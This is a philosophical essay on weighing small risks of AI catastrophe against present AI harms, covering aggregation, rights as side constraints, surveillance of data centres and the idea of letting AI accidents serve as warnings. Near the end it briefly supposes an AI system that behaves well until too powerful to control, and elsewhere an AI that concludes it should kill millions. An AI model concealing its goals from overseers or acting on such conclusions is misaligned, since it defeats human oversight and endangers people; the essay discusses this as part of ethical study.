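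Fischer and his co-author still have to show that nets reduce someone's risk by much more than work against extinction reduces anyone's. This is less obvious than it was for Arthur's patients, because a donor who buys nets does not pick out the children who would otherwise die of malaria. They admit that the reduction for each potential recipient may be fairly small. They also concede that work on AI would beat nets if the danger to people now alive were large enough and the work reduced it by enough, but they doubt that most people's estimates are that high. A tiny reduction in the risk of something far worse than death, such as decades of torture by a misaligned AI, might also give someone a strong claim, though they suspect that the probability is too low for this to matter.

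### Eight hundred unnamed victims

Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, imagines a lottery that will kill 800 of eight million New Yorkers. A rescuer can either stop the lottery or save Ted, a Californian, from certain death. Each New Yorker's risk of dying is only 1 in 10,000. If such a low probability makes a claim irrelevant, the rescuer must save Ted and let 800 people die. Francis considers this a decisive objection to the standard ex ante view.

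Frick knows about this problem. He treats individual claims as only one part of morality, so reasons to promote well-being can still decide the case in favor of the 800. Francis replies that we can't simply add up benefits when weighing these reasons either, or enough headaches would again outweigh deaths. Frick therefore still needs a rule for when risks may be added together.

The ex post view supports saving the 800, but it has another fault. Suppose 99 million people each hold one ticket in a lottery with 100 million tickets, and whoever holds the winning ticket will die. A rescuer can either cancel the lottery or prevent 99 million other people from each breaking a finger. There is a 99 percent chance that somebody will die, so on the ex post view the broken fingers are irrelevant. If Bill were the only ticket holder, his risk would still be one in 100 million, but it clearly wouldn't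 make the broken fingers irrelevant, since people may drive a patient with a broken finger to the hospital even though driving slightly endangers pedestrians. So a claim like Bill's becomes stronger merely because other people also hold tickets. Francis objects that limiting aggregation was meant to assess each person's claim separately.

Together, these two arguments count against Curran's view. If the rescuer should save the 800 rather than Ted, the New Yorkers' claims must be relevant to Ted's. And if a claim's relevance cannot depend on what happens to other people, each New Yorker's claim stays relevant when the danger changes to a 1-in-10,000 chance that all eight million will die together. Francis would remove that danger rather than save 100 Texans from certain death. By the same reasoning, Arthur should fund the research.

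Francis makes this consistent by separating two things that Voorhoeve's rule treats as one. Whether a claim stays relevant depends on how much its holder could lose if things go badly. Its weight, and whether it can make other claims irrelevant, depend on her expected loss. A one-in-two-million chance of death therefore counts when weighed against a certain death, but it cannot make claims to shorter journeys irrelevant, and the claim of the islander under the flight path cannot justify grounding the planes. Curran's reply had assumed that any claim able to compete with a death must also be able to make trivial claims irrelevant.

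An unwelcome result of the proposal is that Francis would let one randomly chosen Californian die to prevent enough migraines in Texas, because no single Californian's risk is large enough to make a migraine irrelevant. Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, finds it bizarre to put a named victim ahead of any number of migraines but not do the same for an unnamed victim. Francis points to in-flight entertainment. Making the screens pollutes the air and, judging from the industry's share of the world economy, may cause 100 to 330 deaths a year, yet it is far from obvious that airlines should give them up. The case for stopping would look stronger if making the screens were certain to kill several known people with a rare allergy every year.

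Campaigners against present AI harms may not like Francis's view, because it gives strong protection only to victims who individually face a high risk. If a chatbot will drive ten of its million users to suicide, and no one knows which ten, each user's risk is 1 in 100,000. The view allows enough small conveniences to outweigh that risk.

### Repeated choices

*Parfit on aggregation and iteration* (2012) recounts Parfit's argument that putting the largest individual claim first can leave everyone worse off. Suppose we ought to give one person another year of life rather than any number of others another minute each. If a community of a million people follows this rule once for each member, everybody gains a year and loses about a million minutes, which is 1.9 years.

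Arthur's choice has the same structure. Suppose his country faces 100,000 separate dangers, and for each one it can either treat ten patients or fund research that cuts everybody's risk by one in two million. If it always treats the patients, it saves a million people, or 1 percent of the population, but the chance that the whole country will be wiped out is about 5 percentage points higher than if it had always funded the research. Before anyone knew who would fall ill, every citizen would have preferred to fund the research every time. Even if the country faces the choice only once, a citizen who does not yet know whether she will be one of the ten gains five times as much from the research as from the treatment.

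Frick's decomposition test limits what such prior agreement can justify. It requires each stage of a policy to be justifiable to each person at the time it is carried out. A scheme that picks people by lottery for lethal medical experiments might improve everybody's prospects, but nobody could justify the experiment to the person picked. If the test also covers refusals to help, a fund that had promised its money to AI research would fail it as soon as ten dying patients applied. The test's drawback is that it forbids some policies that everyone would have chosen for their own good.

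Horton's main argument against partial aggregation itself relies on repetition, and Wu sets it out in three cases. In the first, someone can cure a stranger's headache by snapping her fingers, with a one-in-a-billion chance that another person will die. She should snap, just as people should sometimes drive to buy aspirin for others. In the second, one snap would cure a billion headaches and certainly kill one person, so she must not snap. In the third, she walks down a corridor with a billion buttons, each of which cures one headache and gives one other person a ticket in a lottery that will kill the winner. Pressing any one button seems just like snapping in the first case, so she should press it. But if she presses them all, she cures a billion headaches and kills one person, which she must not do in the second case. Horton concludes that no partially aggregative view can be adequate.

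Wu replies that each choice in a series can be permissible even when the series as a whole is not. Suppose someone likes coffee and tea about equally, so that adding a dollar to either would not settle which to choose. On Monday she may choose tea over coffee plus a dollar, and on Tuesday coffee over tea plus a dollar. But she then ends up with the same two drinks she could have had along with two dollars. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, likewise suggests that people may keep running tiny risks of death to spare others headaches, even knowing that over enough choices somebody will die. That fits ordinary life, but a government setting policy for decades can foresee the whole series, so it is harder for it to defend itself by saying that each step looked acceptable.

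### The volcano above the city

In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran describes what may be the most damaging consequence of her own argument. In her example, a volcano above a city of 10 million people has a 0.05 percent chance of erupting and killing them all. An engineering project would remove the danger, saving 5,000 lives in expectation, but the same money could save one man, Donald, from a fatal illness. Each resident's claim is only a two-thousandth as strong as Donald's, so a contractualist government must treat Donald, whether it judges ex ante or ex post. Since there is nearly always some patient like him, such a government might never pay for disaster prevention. Curran agrees that this is hard to accept.

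One of Curran's replies is to judge whole programs rather than single projects. A government that builds enough flood barriers and evacuation routes can expect to save lives, even if it can't expect this of any one of them. About 6,000 independent projects like the one at the volcano would have a 95 percent chance of preventing at least one disaster. Reaching the same chance with grants like Arthur's would take about six million, and they would have to address different dangers, because two such grants would eliminate his country's whole risk. Curran thinks a program on that scale is impractical. She also objects that a program with a 70 percent chance of saving lives would still lose to Donald unless some aggregation is allowed, and that a worthless project could be justified merely by grouping it with useful ones.

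She also argues that the two kinds of prevention have a low chance of success for different reasons. Earthquake-resistant buildings reliably save lives when an earthquake comes, and the longer they stand, the likelier it is that one will. Attempts to influence the far future have little chance of success because nobody knows how to influence it. This difference may separate preparing for volcanoes from trying to influence the distant future, but it does not settle which of the two AI safety work resembles. A safeguard that would reliably stop a dangerous AI system in the next ten years would resemble an earthquake-resistant building, even if it were never needed. Research that probably won't produce a working safeguard is closer to an attempt to influence the far future.

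Curran grants that others may reject her conclusion and infer instead that the limits on aggregation are mistaken. Heikkinen advises longtermists to do this, since nearly all the projects they favor depend on adding up small benefits or small chances. Curran still thinks that a plausible morality would both forbid running over the man on the track to keep the passengers on time and permit work on catastrophic risks, but she suspects that no theory can consistently do both. Francis's view appears to do so, but it allows migraines to outweigh an unnamed person's death.

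### How large a cut anyone can make

The one-in-a-million risk is invented, and many estimates of the danger from AI, such as Ord's 10 percent, are far higher. The journal version of Curran's paper adds the reply that the citizens' claims are weak mainly because the grant cuts the risk by so little, whatever the risk was to begin with. If Arthur's grant lowered the risk from 50 percent to 49.99995 percent, each citizen would have the same claim on him as before, apart from any extra priority she might deserve for her poor prospects.

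This is correct, but the argument no longer applies when someone can cut the risk by a lot. A policy that lowered everybody's risk from 10 to 9 percent would give each person a claim 20,000 times as strong as a citizen's claim on Arthur (0.01 ÷ 0.0000005). Fischer and his co-author mention a common assumption that work against extinction might reduce a risk by one basis point, or 1 in 10,000. They apply this to risks such as the most serious man-made danger apart from AI, which Ord puts at 1 in 30. For that danger, subtracting one basis point from the probability itself is a reduction thirty times as large as cutting the risk by 1/10,000 of its size.

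| Measure | Cut in each person's risk of death | Strength of claim (citizen's claim on Arthur = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur's grant | 1 in 2,000,000 | 1 |
| A ten-thousandth of a 1-in-30 risk | 1 in 300,000 | about 7 |
| A full basis point off the probability of extinction | 1 in 10,000 | 200 |
| The volcano project | 1 in 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley's package against three dangers | about 1 in 1,800 | 1,100 |
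| AI risk cut from 10% to 9% | 1 in 100 | 20,000 |
| Treatment for one of Arthur's patients | nearly 1 | nearly 2,000,000 |

Even cutting each person's risk by a percentage point leaves their claim a hundred times weaker than a dying patient's. Someone who never aggregates must therefore still treat the patients, and so must a partial aggregationist who ignores claims less than a tenth, or even a fiftieth, as strong as the competing claim. The sacrifice test gives a different result, because many people would think Harry could refuse to cross the road if he had a 1-in-100 chance of being killed. His claim would then pass the test, and if such claims count, 100 million of them add up to a million expected deaths, compared with ten among the patients.

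On the ex post view, however, Arthur still could not tell the patients that he expected to save anyone, because the policy would have a 99 percent chance of making no difference. If Curran insists on a reasonable expectation of saving lives, she has to disregard a 1 percent chance of saving 100 million people, which makes the requirement look doubtful.

The probability of a catastrophe can also be a poor guide to the strength of individual claims, because it can be much higher than each person's risk of dying. In Saeri and colleagues' survey, an event with about a million deaths could count as catastrophic. If such an event killed a million of the world's roughly eight billion people at random, a 10 percent chance of it would give each person a 1 in 80,000 risk of death. Eliminating that risk would satisfy claims only 25 times as strong as the citizens' claims on Arthur. With extinction,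 each person's risk equals the probability of the event, because everyone alive at the time would die.

The same people could have a serious claim on a government and a negligible one on a donor, because the government can remove more of the risk. In an invented example, a worldwide effort could cut the risk of extinction from AI by one percentage point, and each participant's contribution is proportional to its share of the work. A donor who provided a ten-thousandth of the effort would cut everyone's risk by one in a million, twice as much as Arthur does. A company that provided a twentieth would cut it by 1 in 2,000, and a government that provided half would cut it by 1 in 200. If the company's own systems cause the danger, people also have a different kind of claim against it, since they are asking it not to endanger them rather than to help them.

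A government's program consists largely of small grants, many of which do no more than Arthur's. An official who judges the program as a whole may find that every citizen has a substantial claim to it, but one who applies Curran's argument to each grant separately will reject every application as long as the money could save a dying patient.

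## Rights that may not be traded for lower risk

The arguments so far concern whether Arthur must help his patients, who are ill, or somebody else. But many victims of AI needed no help until somebody wronged them. Defenders of rights think this difference matters a great deal, because they accept constraints on what people may do to one another.

The philosopher Robert Nozick called such rights side constraints. Burri (2016) explains in *Personal sovereignty and our moral rights to non-interference* that they work by removing options. Someone pursuing a goal first rules out every act that would violate anybody's rights, then chooses among the rest. Nozick contrasted this with a "utilitarianism of rights", which treats reducing the number of violations as another goal and so permits one violation that prevents two.

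A critic of catastrophe prevention needs to treat rights as constraints on action rather than treat fewer rights violations as a goal, because that goal would again require adding up expected violations. If a reckless developer's AI killed everyone alive, it would violate about eight billion people's right to life. A one-in-a-million chance of that comes to 8,000 expected violations, far more than the number of people wrongly arrested because of a faulty program.

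With rights understood as constraints, the objection runs as follows:

1. Some present AI harms violate people's rights.
2. Nobody may violate a right in order to prevent a greater harm.
3. Putting catastrophe first violates rights in order to prevent a greater harm.

The argument's conclusion is that nobody may put catastrophe first. But premise 1 is true of fewer harms than campaigners tend to assume, and premise 3 is true of only some of the people who put it first.

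### Which present harms violate rights

The philosopher Mathias Risse recommends treating rights as side constraints when the stakes are "asymmetric and irreversible", and his examples include loss of liberty and denial of essential benefits. AI has contributed to both. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches after face-recognition software wrongly matched a blurry image from a store camera to his driver's license photo. He spent about 30 hours in custody. In 2024, the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest people based on a match alone.

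The Dutch tax authority selected childcare-benefit claims for closer checks with a self-learning model, which used non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor. The model was one part of a larger scandal in which officials wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded their benefits back. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Whether these cases break a constraint depends on what constraints forbid, and deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, disagree about that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), some think the strictest duties concern only harm that a person intends. On that view, the Detroit police were careless but broke no such duty, because they did not mean to jail an innocent man. Others start from a right not to have one's body, labor or talents used for others'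 benefit without consent. On that view, a novelist whose books trained a model without her permission has a stronger case than Williams, because the company used her work, while the police did not use Williams for anyone's benefit.

That seems backwards. A broader right not to lose one's liberty without proper evidence fits Williams's case better. The Dutch case is easier to classify, because officials let nationality count against people, and almost any list of rights forbids that. Many other present harms violate no right. A translator who loses her job to a cheaper program may suffer far more than Williams did, but building the program violated none of her rights.

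### Donors, developers and states

Suppose Arthur had to choose between funding AI security research and funding a legal clinic for people the police have wrongly arrested. If he funds the research, some of those people will stay in jail, but he did not put them there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a baby. Someone who holds the baby's head under water until it drowns kills it, while someone who sees it face down in a puddle and does nothing fails to save it. Doing nothing is still a terrible wrong when rescue is easy. But a duty to rescue must be weighed against other duties to rescue, so premise 3 is false of Arthur. He may owe the prisoners help, but how much he owes them is a question for views about priority and claims.

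Premise 3 is true of some developers. Imagine a company that sells face-recognition software to the police, knows that it often picks out the wrong person, and defends the sales by pointing to the safety research they pay for. This company does trade other people's rights for lower risk. It might reply that its engineers can either repair the software or work on safety, but not both. However, it could also withdraw the product, which takes hardly any engineering. The constraint forbids only selling the software as it is, and a company that has stopped doing so may put every engineer it has on catastrophic risk. (It may also owe its past victims compensation.)

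The police make the arrests, though, and the company only supplies a tool. Some deontologists apply constraints much less strictly to people who enable someone else's wrongdoing. That seems too lenient toward a vendor who knows how often the tool fails. Risse warns that saying "the AI decided" can become a new kind of impunity, and proposes separate obligations for developers, deployers and operators.

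A state can violate rights itself or fail to protect people from violations by others. When its own police jail an innocent man or its own tax office profiles foreigners, spending on AI safety is no excuse. When a private company violates someone's rights, the state's fault is a failure to protect. Human rights law requires states to prevent such violations, and also to guard people's lives against known dangers. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life after officials ignored a warning that a rubbish tip might explode. Someone could bring a similar charge against a government that ignored a serious danger from AI. A state that moves inspectors from discrimination cases to AI security therefore has a duty to protect people in both areas, and the constraint against violating rights doesn't determine which duty should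 take priority.

### The argument for staying at the frontier

Some developers who fear a catastrophe still build the most powerful systems they can. Anthropic, for example, has argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier than to leave it to less careful ones. Staying there takes money, data and speed. Anthropic's argument is not about violating rights, but a company could extend it to claim that it may continue a practice that wrongs some people, because stopping would let a company that would do worse take the lead.

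Extended like this, the argument would permit the company to do wrong so that others will not do more of it, which premise 2 rules out. But the conflict arises only for a practice that both violates rights and keeps the company at the frontier. Selling unreliable software to the police is unlikely to keep it there. Training on books without permission may well do so, but whether that violates a right is disputed.

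The company might add that someone else would wrong the same people anyway. Some deontologists treat hastening an imminent harm as different from causing it. For example, a rescuer may cut the rope if a falling climber is dragging him down. But a rival's face-recognition program would make different mistakes, so the company cannot offer this excuse to the man its own program misidentified.

We also have reason to distrust a company that reaches this conclusion. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) argues that developers should train AI systems never to do certain things, whatever the expected benefit. An AI that concludes it ought to kill millions of people is much more likely to have the wrong goals than to have found a case where killing them is right, so an outright ban should improve its behavior.

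The same reasoning applies to companies. Suppose that only one company in twenty would make the world safer by continuing a practice that violates rights, and that every such company would realize it. If half of the other companies would persuade themselves that they too were making the world safer, because the practice is profitable, a company that reaches this conclusion is right only about one time in ten (0.05 ÷ 0.525). Even someone who cares only about results could then favor a firm rule against such practices.

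### The paradox of deontology

If violating a right is so bad, it seems strange for a constraint to forbid one violation that would prevent five. Scheffler (1985) finds a "distinct air of paradox" in any restriction that people may not break even to minimize violations of that same restriction.

In Burri's example, a killer has tied five people to a track and sent a trolley toward them. A bystander on a bridge can save them only by pushing a heavy man into its path, which will kill him. Most people think the bystander may not push. Yet pushing would leave one person murdered instead of five, so if the purpose of the right not to be killed were to prevent murders, the right would defeat that purpose by forbidding the push.

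Burri defends Frances Kamm's answer that rights express each person's inviolability. A person's inviolability depends on what others are permitted to do to her, not on what they actually do. The killer wrongs the five, but he cannot make it permissible to kill them. If the bystander were allowed to push, others would be permitted to sacrifice anyone, including the five. Someone might object that the five lose more by dying than they gain from being inviolable. Burri replies that this status gives people authority over their own bodies and minds, which rational beings value apart from its effect on their welfare.

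Michael Otsuka objects that such authority also includes the power to defend oneself. The five would have more of that power if someone could use the massive man to protect them, so allowing the push might make people more sovereign over their lives overall. Burri agrees that the power to enforce one's rights matters, but denies that it extends to using innocent third parties. This fits the ordinary view that a victim may injure her attacker but may not grab a passerby as a shield.

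Other deontologists locate the constraint in the person who acts. They hold that each of us has a duty not to use the massive man, and that we cannot fulfil it by reducing how often other people use one another. Critics find this self-absorbed because it seems to put one's own innocence ahead of what happens to everyone else. Steuwer (2023), in *Constraints, you, and your victims*, instead appeals to the relation between an agent and the people she would wrong. This account suits the AI cases well, because Williams has a complaint against the Detroit police that he does not have against a philanthropist who never paid for his lawyer.

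### When enough is at stake

An absolutist thinks a constraint holds whatever the consequences. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", which would apply literally to extinction. Few philosophers are now absolutists. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) finds an "illicit slide" from "to some extent" to "entirely" in Nozick's case for constraints.

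Threshold deontologists hold that constraints give way once enough is at stake. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, one may not torture an innocent person to save two lives but may do so to save a thousand, if the threshold lies between those numbers. The threshold can be fixed for all constraints or can rise with the seriousness of the wrong. A sliding scale of this kind suits present AI harms better, because a night in a cell is a serious wrong, but surely one that could be justified by saving fewer lives than torture would require.

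Larry Alexander is the best-known critic of thresholds. *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) reports his basic worry that thresholds are arbitrary additions to a theory that would otherwise face devastating counterexamples. It is hard to explain why the number should be a thousand and not nine hundred. Alexander also imagines a group in danger that is one person short of the threshold. It might then be permissible to pull one more person into danger, so that killing an innocent person to save the whole group becomes allowed. A threshold deontologist could refuse to count anyone put in danger for that purpose, though critics will see this as another arbitrary addition.

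An act certain to prevent human extinction would meet almost any threshold. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, takes a similar view about the design of AI systems. Where safety conflicts with a system's moral rules, he thinks safety should win once the risk of catastrophe is great enough, partly because people can usually reverse a safety measure but cannot undo extinction. That difference is a good reason to have a threshold, but it does little to justify the company's conduct in the example, because selling faulty software to the police is not a safety measure.

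### Acts that may or may not violate a right

In the cases so far, the person acting knows whether she would violate a right, but the police seldom know that a suspect is innocent. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways to apply an absolute constraint under uncertainty. If the constraint forbids any chance of a violation, it forbids almost everything, since driving to the store might kill somebody. If it forbids only violations that are certain to occur, it almost never applies. The third option is to set a probability threshold, below which a good enough result can justify the risk.

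Huemer illustrates the problem with criminal justice. Any court that convicts on less than absolute certainty will almost inevitably punish some innocent people, so an absolute ban on knowingly punishing the innocent would seem to rule out criminal courts altogether. By the same reasoning, police use of face-recognition software does not violate rights merely because the software sometimes errs. Whether it does depends partly on how often the software errs and what else the police check before making an arrest.

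*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson 2006) raises a difficulty for cut-offs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* retells its case of two skiers. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and a sniper can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. The sniper may kill someone who is attacking others on purpose, but never someone who endangers them innocently, and she cannot be sure whether either skier is acting on purpose.

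Suppose the cut-off is a 10 percent chance of killing an innocent person, and each skier has an independent 6 percent chance of being innocent. The sniper may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one of the two is innocent is

1 − 0.94² = 11.6%

so she may not shoot both. She could judge each shot separately, but then she could shoot both skiers with two bullets and not with a single bullet that passed through both, which is absurd. The problem grows with scale. If a police force makes 1,000 arrests, each with a 1 percent chance of being mistaken, it will almost certainly arrest somebody innocent, and on average it will arrest ten.

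Aboodi, Borer and Enoch answer that the cut-off should apply to each person's risk separately. The sniper may then shoot both skiers, because neither has more than a 6 percent chance of being killed while innocent. Huemer objects that this rule permits exposing many people to a risk just below the cut-off but forbids exposing one person to a risk just above it. With a cut-off of 10 percent, the police could arrest a thousand people who each had a 9 percent chance of being innocent, and so jail about 90 innocent people, but could not arrest one person with an 11 percent chance. The rule also doesn't help when the same person faces the risk repeatedly. If each search of a photo database carries a 0.1 percent risk of a wrongful arrest for someone in it, and the cut-off is 1 percent, the eleventh search raises that person's total risk above the cut-off.

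Barrington proposes that AI systems round expected violations instead of ignoring small probabilities. The system gives every violation a negative weight, calculates the expected weight of each option, and rounds it to the nearest multiple of some number. It picks the option whose rounded weight is closest to zero and uses ordinary expected value to break ties. Suppose killing one person has a weight of −1 and the system rounds to the nearest tenth. A 1 percent chance of killing one person has an expected weight of −0.01, which rounds to zero, so enough good could justify it. A 1 percent chance of killing a thousand people has an expected weight of −10, which no amount of good can justify if there is an option that violates nothing. A rule that ignored every 1 percent chance would treat both cases the same way.

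Rounding has its own version of the skier problem. Someone could split a killing that is certain to succeed into a hundred acts, each with a 1 percent chance of causing the death, and each act's risk would round to zero. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once an agent has taken some risk. An AI system that talks to millions of people would then need a running total of the risk from all its conversations, and developers would have to decide whether thousands of copies of one model share a total or keep their own.

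Barrington also accepts an odd result in a case where Ronnie is aiming a revolver at Amber, with one of its 100 chambers loaded. If the loaded chamber is in position, firing will kill Amber, but not firing will cause many other people to die. If it is not, firing will only frighten her, and nobody else is in danger. The 1 percent risk of killing her rounds to zero, so Ronnie should fire if enough lives may depend on it. Yet he should not fire if he knows the chamber in position is loaded, or if he knows it is empty. This violates the sure-thing principle, which holds that if you ought to do something whichever way a question turns out, you ought to do it before you know the answer.

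Barrington thinks the result makes sense, because while Ronnie is unsure, the lives are still at stake and the violation is too unlikely to forbid the shot. But Amber could point out that the shot does good only if it kills her. Alexander has proposed a stricter rule for a related kind of case, under which good results do not count if they come from using somebody as a means. Under a similar rule that excluded any good achieved through a violation, Ronnie should not fire. That rule would also be awkward for a company whose safety research depends on the practice its critics call a violation.

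### A small chance of preventing a vast harm

When the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, the benefit is also uncertain. Suppose it takes a thousand saved lives to justify killing an innocent person. If expected lives count toward that threshold, cutting the risk of extinction by one in eight million is enough, because 8 billion ÷ 8 million = 1,000. Arthur's grant would meet the threshold if it halved a one-in-a-million risk for the whole world, since it would save 4,000 expected lives. If the sum includes 100 trillion future people, a cut of one in 100 billion is enough, so the constraint would protect hardly anyone.

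One could instead require that the act will probably prevent the catastrophe. Like Curran's demand for a reasonable expectation of saving lives, this requirement would give no weight to a policy that cut the risk from 10 to 9 percent. Yet such a policy would save 80 million lives in expectation, which seems enough to justify at least one wrongful arrest.

An intermediate option is to cap the total value of the lives saved. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, saving lives is worth at most 100 and killing an innocent person is worth −1,000. Saving any number of lives then cannot justify an action that is certain to kill an innocent person, but saving enough lives can justify up to a 10 percent risk of doing so. A threshold deontologist would set the cap higher. The table assumes that lives count one for one up to 10,000 and that further lives add nothing.

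| Certain violation | Lives needed to justify it (invented) | Cut in extinction risk needed, no cap | Cut needed, cap of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing an innocent person | 1,000 | 1 in 8 million | 10 percentage points |
| A wrongful arrest | 10 | 1 in 800 million | 0.1 percentage points |

Under the cap, a company's safety work that lowered everyone's risk by 0.05 percentage points would not justify even one wrongful arrest, whereas without the cap it would justify 400,000.

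The cap is as arbitrary as the threshold, and it is a bad guide to rescue because it would favor saving 10,000 people for certain over a 99 percent chance of saving eight billion. A deontologist could avoid this by using the cap only to decide when a right gives way, and counting every life in full when choosing among options that violate nobody's rights. That seems the best version of the position, and it fits Nozick's view that constraints remove options before anyone compares the rest.

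Violating a right to reduce risk is justified only if the reduction is large enough and nothing milder could achieve it. A company that sells a defective product to fund research can rarely show that nothing milder would work, because it could usually pay for the same research in some other way. A government has a better case when the measure that prevents the catastrophe itself infringes people's rights.

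## Which means of preventing catastrophe rights allow

Some ways of preventing a catastrophe restrict or injure people. Philosophers have developed tests for such measures mainly by thinking about self-defense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes a jealous man trying to kill someone whose only way to survive is to kill him. Philosophers call the attacker liable to this harm, meaning that he has no right against it. He has no grounds for complaint and may not fight back. Someone who turns a runaway trolley away from five people and toward one workman needs a different justification, because the workman has done nothing to lose his rights. Killing him can be justified only as the lesser evil, which requires the good achieved to be much greater than the harm. Many people think that someone still owes compensation for his death.

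Philosophers disagree about what makes a person liable. Suppose a careful driver loses control of a well-kept car, which will kill a pedestrian unless the pedestrian blows it up. Jeff McMahan thinks the driver is liable, though not to blame, because she chose to do something she knew was risky. Others think only blameworthy people are liable. AI developers who fear a catastrophe but do not intend one are more like the driver than the jealous attacker, although they know more than the driver about the danger they are creating.

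Even a liable person may be harmed only if the harm is proportionate and necessary. Using a flamethrower to stop a slap would be disproportionate. Harm is necessary if no less harmful option would do, but harm to a liable person counts for less in this comparison. McMahan argues that a victim should break an attacker's arm rather than do a smaller injury to a bystander. Necessity also depends on how likely each option is to work. If killing an attacker has a 90 percent chance of saving the victim and breaking his arm has a 10 percent chance, killing him is probably necessary. If breaking his arm has a 70 percent chance, killing him may not be. Many philosophers also think harming someone as a means is harder to justify than harming them as a side effect.

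Human-rights law has a similar test for states. *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2014), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), explains how it applies to surveillance. A clear, public law must authorize the measure, which must serve a legitimate aim, be the least intrusive way of achieving it, and be proportionate. The government has to prove all this, including that the measure has "some chance of achieving that goal", and cannot rely on the size of the threat alone.

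### Inspecting data centers or watching everyone

A government might license and inspect every computing facility large enough to train the most powerful AI systems, and require operators to report long training runs. The main burden would fall on companies that have chosen a risky activity. If fairness requires people to bear the burdens of the risks they create, these companies have little to complain about. This holds even if they have done nothing wrong, just as people can owe taxes without having done anything wrong.

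The law would also have to protect the facilities' customers. Data centers hold private messages and medical records as well as AI models, and OHCHR says that collecting data about people's communications interferes with their privacy even if nobody looks at the data. Inspectors should therefore measure how much computing power a customer uses, and for what kind of job, without reading what people write to a chatbot. Even limited powers can grow, and OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2022) warns of "function creep", in which governments use surveillance systems for new purposes.

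The philosopher Nick Bostrom has considered much wider surveillance. His vulnerable-world hypothesis is that some future invention could devastate civilization unless governments became far better at stopping people from using it. According to the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, he has suggested that everyone could wear a necklace-like "freedom tag" with cameras, and that AI could monitor the recordings. He told the newspaper that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". In it, he argues that a general ability to protect civilization from such inventions would require both extremely effective policing, supported by mass surveillance, and better ways of solving the worst international coordination problems.

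The tags would restrict billions of people who threaten nobody. Suppose 8,000 of the world's eight billion people are planning mass murder, and the system detects all of them but also flags one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag about eight million innocent people, a thousand for every plotter. OHCHR similarly argues that a program is not proportionate just because it finds the people it is looking for, since its effect on everyone else also counts.

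In practice, surveillance often works less well than this. OHCHR reports that one widely used system for detecting gunshots was wrong 89 percent of the time, and that most studies find cameras reduce some kinds of crime modestly at most. Surveillance also affects people it never flags. In one study, between 34 and 61 percent of writers, depending on the country, had avoided certain topics or considered avoiding them because they feared government surveillance. OHCHR concludes that general monitoring of people in public spaces is almost always disproportionate.

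Bostrom's scenario could be an exception. If anyone could wipe out a city with materials found in a kitchen, inspecting a few large buildings would be useless, and watching everyone might be the only thing that worked. But as long as training the most dangerous AI systems takes a large facility, governments can inspect those facilities instead, which is much less intrusive. This could change if ordinary computers became able to train such systems. Monitoring home computers would then need a separate justification, because the argument for inspecting data centers depends on the inspections affecting few people.

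### Accidents as warnings

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that preventing AI accidents may make extinction more likely, because people who never see AI do serious harm will not support a ban on dangerous research. They suggest it might be better to let accidents happen and use them to campaign for a ban. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, a reply in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Sterri and Skjelbred accept that humanity may need a ban but doubt that letting accidents happen is a permissible or effective way to get one.

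Whether it is permissible to let accidents happen in order to build support for a ban depends on how it is done. Campaigners wrong nobody by calling for a ban after an accident they could not have prevented. A donor who funds the campaign instead of accident prevention is only choosing whom to help. But a developer that leaves a safeguard out of its own product, hoping that the resulting deaths will frighten the public, is itself endangering its users. It also uses them as a means, because the plan works only if people see them suffer.

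An outsider who could easily prevent the accident would not be innocent either. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sally could pull Jimmy out of a river but refuses because she doesn't want to get her shoes wet. Some philosophers think this makes her liable to lose a finger if that is what it takes to save him.

Expected value could still favor leaving out the safeguard. Suppose this will kill 1,000 people. There is a 30 percent chance that the deaths will cause enough alarm, a 20 percent chance that the alarm will then lead to a lasting worldwide ban, and a 10 percent chance that such a ban will prevent an extinction that would otherwise have happened. The chance that the plan works is

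0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.6%

which is worth 48 million expected lives in a world of eight billion. But there is a 99.4 percent chance that the 1,000 people will die without preventing extinction. A deontologist who counts no more than 10,000 lives when deciding whether a right gives way would put the benefit at only 60 expected lives.

Sterri and Skjelbred argue that the real chances are low. Companies that profit from AI could present a small accident as a fixable technical fault, and a very large one might come too late. An AI system might also behave well until it is too powerful for anyone to control, in which case there would be no warning. Their main ethical objection is that the strategy makes serious harm more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be needed.

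Appealing to necessity is also a problem when the person doing so helped create the necessity. If someone destroys his own stun gun and then says he has to shoot an attacker dead, it is his own fault that he has no milder option. A campaigner who allows accidents so that governments will accept emergency powers is in a similar position. She may be right that only emergency powers will work by then, but she is partly responsible for that.

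Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, make a related argument that does not depend on frightening anyone. A rock climber who is certain to fall asks for chalk when she is four feet off the ground. It is better to refuse, because the chalk would only let her climb higher and fall further. If AI is certain to fail, and its failures get worse as it gets more powerful, then safety measures that postpone the first failure also make it worse. They present this as a puzzle whose conclusion is hard to believe.

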